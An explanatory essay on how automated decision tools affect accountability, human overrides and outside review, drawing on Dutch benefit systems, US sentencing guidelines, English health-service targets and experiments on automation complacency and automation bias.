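# How automated decision tools affect accountability, overrides and checks on powerful decision-makers

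## What is accountability, and where does an automated decision tool enter?

An automated decision tool is software that makes, recommends or scores a decision about people. The simplest tools apply fixed rules, for example to calculate a family's child benefit from the children's ages. Others estimate a risk from past cases, and the newest use language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) to draft replies or carry out tasks. Governments, courts, armies and large firms all use such tools, often on a large scale. In the mid-2010s, computers in the Netherlands settled about 90 percent of the 11 million income tax returns that citizens filed each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020).

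The people who run these organisations work under several restraints: they hear about their mistakes, their subordinates sometimes refuse to go along with a bad decision, and outside bodies can demand an explanation. A tool that handles routine cases well could weaken those restraints, because fewer people look closely at its output. It could also strengthen them, because software can keep a fuller record than a clerk does. To tell which happens, we need to know what the restraints are and where the tool affects them.

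### Accountability as a relation

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a word of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a meaning narrow enough that one could check whether a given official is accountable. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is the body to which the actor answers, such as a parliament, court, auditor, ombudsman or electorate.

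The relation has three phases. First, the actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can then question the actor about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a blocked decision, a minister's resignation or bad publicity. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot force an agency to do anything, but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, whether or not they follow in a particular case.

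The definition excludes much of what is often mistaken for accountability. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but it is accountable only if a forum can examine the code, ask questions and act on the answers. Orders and budgets can control an agency, but they do not oblige anyone to explain anything. Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider can hardly tell who did what, and forums tend to blame the whole organisation or its head instead. An automated tool adds more contributors, some of whom work for another company.

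### Feedback, override and outside review

Accountability usually comes after a decision and from outside the organisation. Two other restraints work mainly inside it, and a hypothetical example from *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish them. In the example, a program refuses a benefit to anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule looks neutral, but it could deny the benefit to women on maternity leave.

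A caseworker who notices this can grant the benefit anyway. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. It can spare the applicant the wrong decision, which a later appeal cannot do. But it settles only one case and leaves the rule unchanged, and the next mother may get a less attentive caseworker.

Feedback is information about the results of past decisions that reaches someone able to change future ones. If the agency counts its overrides and sees that many concern new mothers, it can rewrite the rule for everybody. This comes too late for the women it has already refused, and a manager can read the figures and do nothing. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds such a step to the end of Bovens's sequence, so that a change to the system follows judgement and sanction, because the purpose of looking back is to guide later decisions.

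Outside review is the remaining check when nobody inside an agency wants to know about a problem. A court can hold that the six-month rule is unlawful even if every official applied it faithfully, and it can make the agency answer for it. But courts see only the cases that someone brings, often years later, and they depend on records that the agency kept.

### The tools and the people around them

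What an official or an auditor can do with a tool depends partly on how it works. Several American states run their benefits on hand-coded systems, in which people write the rules. Rystrøm and colleagues note that failures in these systems typically came from programmers miscoding the rules. Anyone with access can read the rules, but a person may not be able to follow how thousands of them interact.

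A statistical risk score is calculated using a rule derived from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a case, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability, so an auditor can read the weights. With more complex models, such as neural networks, even experts cannot trace how the inputs produce the score, so auditors have to feed in test cases and examine the resulting scores. Amazon abandoned a job-application screening tool that marked down mentions of women's colleges, although no single line of the program contained that bias.

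Any of these tools can either decide or recommend. A recommendation appears on a screen as a number or a proposed action, and a person signs off on it. The distinction matters in law, but we can infer little from it about how much thought the person gives before signing off.

Using a language model brings in an outside company, which has trained the model for general purposes. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model can also give a fluent explanation of its output that does not reflect how it produced that output. Some models now work as agents, which use other software to carry out a series of steps, and public bodies may find these hard to supervise. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*.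 They heard that compliance units step in at set moments, such as a new project or a new use of data, and that supervision does not generally continue after approval. Six interviews are thin evidence about public bodies in general, but approval at set moments is poorly suited to software that acts continuously.

At least five parties are involved when an organization uses an automated decision tool. The frontline official (a caseworker, judge or police officer) sees the individual case. A manager buys the tool and decides how many people it will flag by setting its thresholds, such as the score above which a family is investigated. The political or corporate head is accountable for the whole operation and rarely sees a case. The vendor knows how the tool works and may treat that as a trade secret. The person affected often knows facts that the tool lacks and has the least power to get them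 considered.

Introducing a tool shifts authority among these people. Josh Kroll, in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, describes how credit scoring moved lending decisions from the banker who knew the customer to the underwriting department. The banker could no longer make sensible exceptions, but exceptions had often gone to the well-connected. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) observes that civil servants may also justify a decision by citing a tool's output, much as they have always cited rules and precedent.

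### Where a tool gets in the way

Madalina Busuioc, who also studies public administration, applied Bovens's three phases to algorithms that advise human officials. She argues in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a forum has to examine both how the tool reached its output and what the official did with it.

People may lack information about a tool because its model is unreadable or too large to understand, or because the vendor keeps it secret. For example, the vendor of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, keeps its model secret. Journalists at ProPublica found patterns in the score's errors only by matching its predictions against what defendants later did.

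Discussion also becomes harder, because a forum that asks why the tool gave a particular score may not get a true answer. Engineers can build a second, simpler program to explain the first, but its explanation is approximate and may rest on different variables. Design choices also contain value judgements, such as which definition of fairness to use when no single score can satisfy them all, and a forum cannot question these choices if it does not know that anyone made them.

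The last phase depends on the other two. People who cannot find out how a score arose have trouble contesting it, and so they get no redress. Without their complaints, which Busuioc calls "fire alarms", the organisation also loses the feedback it would use to correct the tool. This link between outside complaints and internal correction is the most useful part of the analysis.

Busuioc's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often any of this occurs. It also focuses heavily on neural networks, although systems are often obscure for more ordinary reasons. Zouridis and colleagues looked at the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax, which do little more than arithmetic, and found that even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from software that had grown over many years. Busuioc also cites work in which models with two or three variables predicted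 reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137, so an accurate model does not always have to be obscure. Kroll points out that software can record the facts, the rule and the outcome of every decision for later review. That seems right, but someone has to request this feature when the agency buys the system.

### One claim, three kinds of bureaucracy

Busuioc is mostly concerned with what a forum can see, but it also matters whom the forum should question. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed large public agencies and where discretion, the room to choose how a rule applies, ended up. One of their cases was the Dutch student grant. Suppose the applicant's parent is a small shopkeeper with untidy accounts.

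Before the mid-1960s, an official in what Bovens and Zouridis call a street-level bureaucracy handled the student's claim. The official estimated the parents' income and might ring the student or the dean to ask about the student's progress. A woman might get less, on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education. The official's power was arbitrary, but a superior had to sign the decision, and there was an identifiable person to question about it.

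Computers then took over one step after another. By the early 1980s the official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, which in practice meant pressing a button. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, and the computer made the decision and printed it. This is the screen-level bureaucracy. The shopkeeper's income is now a figure in a box, and nobody looks at the file unless the student formally objects.

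In the system-level bureaucracy that began to emerge in the late 1990s, the student enters the data directly and the income figure comes from the tax authority. The remaining staff design and link systems, manage them, or deal with questions and objections. A mistake in the tax data now carries over into the grant calculation, and it can be hard to correct. In the linked systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a wrong entry and could only attach a note to it.

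Discretion has moved to the people who turn the law into software, because someone still has to decide what vague terms mean. In an example from Bovens and Zouridis, designers programmed an interpretation of student travel expenses that the administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading affects every applicant, while a prejudiced official harms only those whose cases they handle. However, a single ruling can also correct the misreading for every applicant.

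Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" laws, and they count the loss of the official at the window as a gain in equal treatment. Zouridis and colleagues later added that ministers and top managers keep the formal power to approve each change. Others doubt that front-line officials lose their discretion so completely. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that tools redistribute discretion across levels. In their Danish example, caseworkers could still reject a tool's suggestions about jobseekers, while in a Brazilian one, commanders could see more of what police officers did.

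The later history of the student grant supports the idea of redistribution. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the agency now in charge, used a risk profile to pick out students who might be claiming the higher grant while living with their parents. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*, the profile disproportionately selected students with a migration background, and the discrimination worsened at every later stage. At one of those stages, staff who evaluated the results by hand amplified the bias, as the magazine reported in *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. DUO lost a quarter of the cases that went to court, yet the pattern came out only when journalists investigated in 2023. The state has since accepted liability and set aside 80 million euros.

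### The claim as a chain

The claim that reliable tools weaken the restraints on powerful people has four links, and each needs its own evidence.

If a tool is right in routine cases, the people who use it may come to check it less, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. They may then miss errors concentrated in unusual cases, which average accuracy can hide. Suppose a tool errs in 2 percent of all cases, one case in twenty is unusual, and the tool errs in 30 percent of the unusual ones. Three quarters of its errors then fall on unusual cases, while an official working through ordinary cases meets an error only about once in 190. To test whether people check less, experimenters can plant errors and count how many people catch them.

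Officials may then override the tool less often because they notice less. Overriding may instead become harder and riskier for them, because they have to write a justification and take the blame if the decision goes badly. Even an official who sees an error may let it stand for this reason. A low override rate doesn't prove much by itself, since officials have little reason to depart from a tool that is nearly always right. One also has to know whether they override it when it is wrong.

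The next link is that errors stop reaching the people in charge. When officials miss an error, they can still learn of it from the person it hurt, but only if the complaint reaches someone who can change the tool. An agency that settles complaints one at a time may never see that they share a cause. The evidence for this link is the history of known failures, especially how long after the first complaints they were corrected.

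Last, a court, an auditor or another outside body may accept the tool's output because it cannot examine the tool, or because the tool's good general record makes the particular decision look sound. The ruling on travel expenses shows that courts do not always defer in this way. When outside bodies keep questioning decisions, they can still make an organisation correct errors it has stopped noticing, though later, and after those errors have harmed more people.

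## What did earlier technocratic tools do to accountability?

Officials used formulas, grids and numerical targets long before software could apply them, and researchers have had decades to study what happened to the checks on those officials. The best evidence comes from the American federal courts, where a mechanical sentencing rule bound judges for almost twenty years and then stopped being binding, while many courts kept assigning cases to judges at random. The older history of cost-benefit analysis helps explain why anyone wants such a rule.

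### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 2020), first published in 1995, the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement and are strong enough to challenge it, rather than because calculation is more accurate. Experts under attack can point to a rule and argue that anybody who applied it would have reached the same answer. Experts whom everyone trusts have little need for this defence, and so little reason to tie themselves to a rule.

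Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams, harbours and flood defences. A project could go ahead only if the Corps estimated that its benefits would exceed its costs. According to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so there was little need for a standard method. Around 1940 utility companies and railways began to attack the figures, and the Corps needed rules it could defend. Porter (2007) notes in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers had developed cost-benefit analysis as a practical routine, and economists joined in only later. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that politicians and rival agencies in France and Britain found it harder to challenge the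 judgement of technical elites than those in the United States did.

The calculation restrained the Corps to some extent, since a railway could now dispute a particular estimate. But the Corps also had to please members of Congress who wanted projects in their districts, and what counted as a benefit was negotiable. When a powerful opponent appeared, the argument tended to shift from the arithmetic to the quality of the expert witnesses, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology. The rule probably worked as a check mainly where somebody could afford to redo the calculations. Railways and utilities could, but a family whose farm lay in the path of a reservoir probably could not.

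### What audits and categories leave out

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors had too much to inspect and could rarely judge teaching or medical care directly, so they examined the organisation's own system for controlling that work. They checked whether procedures existed and whether staff had documented that they followed them. An organisation could therefore pass its audit while doing poor work, and its staff had a reason to put effort into records that auditors could check.

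American courts met a similar difficulty with expert agencies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that judges who could not redo an agency's science required records, reasons and disclosure from it. These requirements kept review possible, but judges increasingly reviewed the procedure instead of the substance. The procedure also became slow and laborious. A recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, and it took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Neither Power nor Caputo measures how often well-documented decisions are bad. Still, their argument is a reason not to treat a complete log of a tool's outputs as proof that anyone has reviewed them.

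James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about information that official records leave out. Governments use surnames, land registers and standard measures to simplify the world so that distant officials can tax and plan, and Scott calls the result legibility. One of his examples is German scientific forestry, in which foresters who counted only timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first planting grew well, but later plantings did badly because clearing the undergrowth had damaged the soil. Villagers had meanwhile lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters' tables did not record.

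The simplification in this example worked well for decades before anyone could see the damage. Scott does not condemn simplification in general, and he attributes the worst disasters to states that imposed their schemes on people too weak to resist. A crude category therefore does most harm where the people who know it is wrong cannot get it changed.

### A grid for sentencing

Before 1987, an American federal judge could impose almost any sentence within the limits set by statute, and appeal courts rarely reviewed the sentence. In a 1974 study, 50 judges in and around New York received identical case files. For one defendant, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison, and the most severe chose twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Different assumptions about parole may explain some of the gap. Liberals and conservatives in Congress agreed that judges had too much power, and in 1984 they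 created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines.

*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) explains how the guidelines calculate a sentencing range. Each crime has a starting level on a 43-level scale, such as 4 for trespass and 32 for kidnapping. The judge adds levels for factors such as the use of a gun and subtracts them if the defendant accepts responsibility. Earlier convictions add points, such as three for each prison sentence of more than thirteen months, and the total places the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. The judge then finds the range for that level and category in a table of 258 boxes. A kidnapper with no record and three levels off for accepting responsibility has a range of 87 to 108 months. The top of a range may exceed the bottom by at most 25 percent or six months, whichever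 is greater.

Judges could lawfully depart from the range in two situations. They could do so in an atypical case if they explained on the record which circumstance the Commission had failed to consider adequately. The prosecution could then appeal against a lower sentence and the defendant against a higher one. Judges could also go below the range for a defendant who had helped to prosecute somebody else, but only if the prosecutor asked them to. Departures became even rarer after 2003, when Congress narrowed the permitted grounds and told appeal courts to review downward departures without deferring to the trial judge.

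Sentences depended less on the judge under the sentencing grid. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges in the same office who received their cases at random, so that over many cases a difference in average sentence reflects the judge and not the crimes. The expected gap between two judges fell from 17 percent of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11 percent in 1988–93. In months it fell only from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had grown longer. This was a real but modest restraint on arbitrary power. It does not show that the more uniform sentences were just, and Anderson and colleagues caution that the guidelines may have treated unlike cases alike.

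Much of the discretion that judges lost went to prosecutors. Departures for defendants who helped the prosecution rose from less than 5 percent of cases in 1989 to nearly 20 percent in 1994, while judges departed for atypical circumstances in only 10 to 12 percent. Prosecutors also chose the charge, at a time when Congress was attaching high minimum sentences to nearly all drug offences. In many plea bargains the two sides agreed on the facts that the judge would enter into the calculation. We cannot attribute all of this to the grid, since the minimum sentences were separate laws. But the reform shifted power from judges, who sentence in open court and give reasons for departures, to prosecutors, whose charging decisions are far less visible. Discretion also shifts in a system-level bureaucracy, but there it moves to the designers of the software rather than, as in the courts, to the people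 who supply the inputs.

### What changed when the grid became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. Judges must still calculate the range, but they may now sentence outside it (a variance). In two 2007 rulings, the Court told appeal courts to defer to a judge's reasons for a variance and let judges reject the Commission's policies outright. Together, these rulings made it fairly easy for judges to justify overriding the guidelines, which had been hard before.

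Differences between judges then doubled. According to Yang, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.6 extra months in prison before *Booker* and 5.3 extra months after the 2007 rulings. The published version of the article (Yang, 2014) also reports a doubling, using a smaller sample of almost 400,000 defendants. Judges appointed after *Booker* departed from the guidelines more often than colleagues who had worked under the binding rules. This suggests that people who have long followed a tool may keep following it when they no longer have to.

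Prosecutors account for part of the change. When Yang left out cases with mandatory minimum sentences, the measured disparity fell by almost half, and prosecutors appeared to apply the minimums selectively, depending on which judge had the case. There is also some evidence of racial bias. *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found that black defendants received sentences two months longer than those of comparable white defendants after *Booker*, and that prosecutors responded to the judges' new freedom by charging black defendants with binding minimums. Other researchers found no significant change in the racial gap in sentence length, so this result is less settled than the growth in differences between judges.

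Twenty years on, judges still follow the grid about half the time. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers 66,036 cases from the 2025 fiscal year:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% |
| Below the range, with the prosecution's support | 25.2% |
| Below the range, without it | 18.6% |
| Above the range | 4.8% |

The share of sentences within the range varied widely by type of case and by district. Immigration cases made up more than a third of the total, and judges sentenced 70 percent of them within the range, compared with about 40 percent of all other cases. The share was 75 percent in southern Georgia and 12 percent in northern California. In most of the cases that ended below the range, the prosecution had proposed the lower sentence or agreed to it. Counting overrides without accounting for this would greatly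 exaggerate how often judges resist the other officials in the courtroom.

TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, compared judges within 159 federal courthouses. In five courthouses, the judges' median sentences differed by more than 60 months. In seven there was no difference, and in another thirty the difference was six months or less. Evidently, judges in some courthouses sentence alike under the advisory grid, while in others the sentence still depends on which judge hears the case, much as it did before the grid.

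Whether *Booker* improved sentencing depends on what one wants from it. There is no agreed correct sentence to compare a departure with, so greater disparity may mean more prejudice, more attention to the individual, or both. When the Commission surveyed trial judges in 2010, 75 percent thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best and 3 percent preferred the binding one, though judges are not neutral about their own powers. The guidelines also created a public record of sentencing that had no equivalent before them, and this clear gain for accountability survived *Booker*. Courts still report to the Commission how each sentence compares with the guideline range and usually why it differs, and anyone can look up the totals by district and type of crime.

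### Targets in the English health service

While the sentencing grid constrained individual decisions, English health ministers used numbers to control whole organisations. From 2001 they published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, based mainly on a few key targets such as waiting times. They later rated ambulance and other trusts too. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad rating, as happened at six of the twelve hospitals that received no stars in the first year.

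Reported performance in England improved. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that in March 2003 almost no patients in England had waited more than twelve months for a planned admission, compared with 10, 16 and 22 percent in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. All four countries also adopted a target that ambulances should reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that the number of English ambulance trusts meeting it rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. The Welsh service missed the target, and the Welsh government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60.

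Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and the records of some showed a suspicious spike in response times at eight minutes. Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. They also put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

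Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. Trusts supplied many of the figures by which ministers rated them, and ministers had little reason to question good results. The available outside evidence cast doubt on the figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported seeing 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. The targets made managers unusually answerable to ministers and the public, but also gave them a motive to distort the data used to hold them to account.

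Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but add independent audits of the data, less predictable measurement, and visits in person. They noted that nursing home inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from a member of staff. Bevan and Hamblin defend the ratings more strongly. They argue that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, so a government should expect gaming and plan for it. The comparison with Wales gives this argument some support.

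### Tools that learn from data

People are likely to game machine learning tools as they gamed targets. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later statistical analysis of deaths in general practices would have singled him out in 1988, but it used records from a time when no doctor expected them to be used this way. Had Shipman known the threshold, he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below it, while innocent doctors with elderly patients came under suspicion. Similarly, a model that is accurate on past records may become less accurate once the people who produce the data know what it is for. Keeping the threshold secret would help, but it would also make the tool harder to contest. As a compromise, Bevan and Hood suggest that the agency publish the procedure in advance and the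 details afterwards.

The people who supply the inputs will probably also keep their influence when the tool is automated. A pretrial risk score, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, depends on earlier choices by police and prosecutors, much as the sentencing grid does. If the score is learned from past cases, it also depends on the choices of whoever selected those cases.

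Complex learned models are harder to challenge than the older tools. A defence lawyer can recalculate a sentencing range by hand and show the judge that the offence level is wrong. The railways could challenge the Corps's calculations in much the same way. With a complex learned model, a lawyer can check the facts that went in but may have no way to check how much weight each one received. Such a model is as consistent as the sentencing grid, at least for identical inputs, but it lacks the simple calculation that let outsiders find mistakes.

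Even rules that outsiders can read may become less effective as insiders learn them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a mathematical model to argue that standardised checks expose violations at first, but later help a new government learn which abuses will pass. Any fixed procedure can have this effect. Peterson expects AI to strengthen it, because agencies can use language models for many kinds of work and officials can revise a submission until it clears review. The result is theoretical and nobody has yet measured the effect, but it fits the behaviour of the ambulance trusts, which knew the exact eight-minute cutoff.

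## Why does a tool that is usually right get checked less?

Officials may stop checking a reliable tool because they cannot stay attentive, or because they judge that another check is not worth the effort. Psychologists have mostly studied the first cause, and economists the second. An agency needs to know which cause applies, because reducing distractions may help an official who is trying to check and failing, but will not persuade one who has decided that checking is not worth the effort.

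### The limits of attention

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that when engineers automate most of the work of running an industrial plant or aircraft, they leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

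Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the system. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". A caseworker who must approve a risk score based on more than a hundred variables is in a similar position.

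A decade later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

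This finding is narrower than the common summary that people stop watching good machines. Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so the experiment is better evidence about predictability than about high accuracy. The effect also seems to have depended on competing tasks. A caseworker with a queue of files and a ringing telephone is in much the same situation as the simulated pilots, but an auditor whose whole job is to examine a sample of the tool's outputs is not.

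In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later experiments and similarly concluded that complacency arises when other work competes for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. They also reviewed automation bias, which covers both following a tool's wrong advice and missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. It affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. An agency that merely tells its officials to stay critical should therefore not expect this to reduce the bias much.

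Radiologists make both kinds of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. In a smaller study, ten British readers typically found 71 percent of certain cancers when working alone, but only 39 percent when working with software that failed to flag those cancers.

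Both studies used far more errors than a real screening tool would make, so they show that the bias exists but not how often it does harm. The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### The cost of effort

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out the economic explanation in a model of a recruiter who screens job candidates with the help of a tool. The tool gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision is a number *a*. When *a* is 1 the scores are pure noise. As *a* rises, the scores of good candidates move towards 1 and those of bad candidates towards 0. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

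p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can accept the score or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth but has a cost, *C*, expressed as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. It is worthwhile only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, that is, when the tool leaves enough doubt.

Suppose that half the candidates are good and that investigating a candidate costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth. With a tool that is right 65 percent of the time on its own, the recruiter investigates about 90 percent of candidates, and 98.6 percent of the final decisions are correct. With a tool that is right 75 percent of the time, the recruiter investigates only 60 percent of candidates, and 96 percent of the final decisions are correct. If the tool keeps improving, the share of correct decisions eventually rises again, because the tool makes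 so few errors for the recruiter to miss.

It is rational for the recruiter in this example to check less, because the effort saved is worth more to the recruiter than the accuracy lost. But a good candidate whom the recruiter wrongly rejects gets none of that saving. The model exaggerates the loss of accuracy by assuming that a recruiter who investigates never makes mistakes. Dell'Acqua notes that with a fallible recruiter, accuracy would fall at first as the tool improved, then rise above its starting point.

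To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications were based on an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Each recruiter was randomly assigned no tool, a perfect tool, or a tool that was right about 85 percent or about 75 percent of the time. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was. The results below cover the 32 applications each recruiter assessed after a practice period and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

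| Outcome | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|
| How often recruiters followed the tool | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application, compared with no tool | +10.0 seconds | −1.4 seconds |
| Correct decisions, compared with no tool | +3.1 points | +2.1 points |
| Ten-point accuracy score, compared with no tool | +0.29 | +0.08 |

Recruiters without a tool spent about 20 seconds on an application and were right 72 percent of the time. The difference in time spent with the two tools is large and statistically clear. The difference in correct decisions is not statistically clear, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time if the tools had the same effect (p = 0.52). The ten-point score, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence, shows a borderline difference (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

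The experiment is therefore good evidence that people work less hard with a better tool, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result. The difference in effort arose because the less accurate tool made recruiters work longer, while those with the 85 percent tool worked about as long as recruiters with no tool. Recruiters using the 85 percent tool were right about 74 percent of the time, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

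A larger experiment supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

### Who saves and who loses

An invented example shows how a sensible decision by an agency can leave the public worse off. The agency uses a tool to decide 10,000 cases. A check by an official costs £10 and catches 90 percent of errors, and each error that gets through costs the agency £500. On average, a check saves the agency £450 multiplied by the tool's error rate, so it is worth the £10 only if the tool errs in more than about 2.2 percent of cases.

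If the tool errs in 5 percent of cases, a check saves £22.50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the agency checks every case. Officials catch 450 of the 500 errors, leaving 50. The agency then buys a better tool, which errs in 1 percent of cases. A check now saves only £4.50, which is less than it costs, so the agency stops checking and all 100 errors remain. The new tool makes a fifth as many errors, but twice as many people receive a wrong decision. The agency's total cost still falls, from £125,000 to £50,000.

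But suppose each error costs the claimant £5,000, and we count that loss instead of the agency's. The better tool without checks then costs £500,000, while the worse tool with checks costs £350,000. It would be best to buy the better tool and keep checking, but the agency would have to spend an extra £55,000 to protect claimants from a loss that does not appear in its accounts.

| Tool and checks | Errors left | Cost counting the agency's loss | Cost counting the claimants' loss |
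|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, all cases checked | 50 | £125,000 | £350,000 |
| 1% errors, no checks | 100 | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| 1% errors, 200 unusual cases checked | 46 | £25,000 | £232,000 |
| 1% errors, all cases checked | 10 | £105,000 | £150,000 |

The third row depends on where the errors are. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 cases are unusual and that the better tool errs in 30 percent of them. These cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, and the tool errs in 0.4 percent of the other 9,800. Checking an unusual case saves the agency £135 on average, so even by its own accounts the agency should check those 200. It would spend £2,000 on checks and leave fewer errors than it did with the old tool.

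To do this, the agency has to know which cases are unusual, but it has just stopped collecting the information that would help it find out. The tool may not flag them either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical software, warns that a usually reliable system may give a confident but wrong answer on a case unlike those it was trained on, and that a busy clinician may not question it.

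### When less checking is the right choice

The example assumes that officials never overturn a correct decision. If they overturned 1 percent of the better tool's correct decisions, they would create 99 new errors while fixing 90. As a tool improves, checkers must be more careful to fix more errors than they create, which weakens the case for checking everything.

People can also trust a tool too little. Dell'Acqua cites experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms perform better than they do. This is called algorithm aversion. In Dell'Acqua's model, aversion improves decisions because people who underrate the tool investigate more. But that result again depends on investigation being infallible, and when it isn't, an official who doubts the tool can make a decision worse by replacing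 good advice with a poor guess.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, provide the main evidence against the view that better tools lead to worse decisions. They paid people to judge whether statements were true, with the help of an AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. People put in less effort when the estimate was confident, but the loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of the better information. Their larger mistake was to give the estimate too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI.

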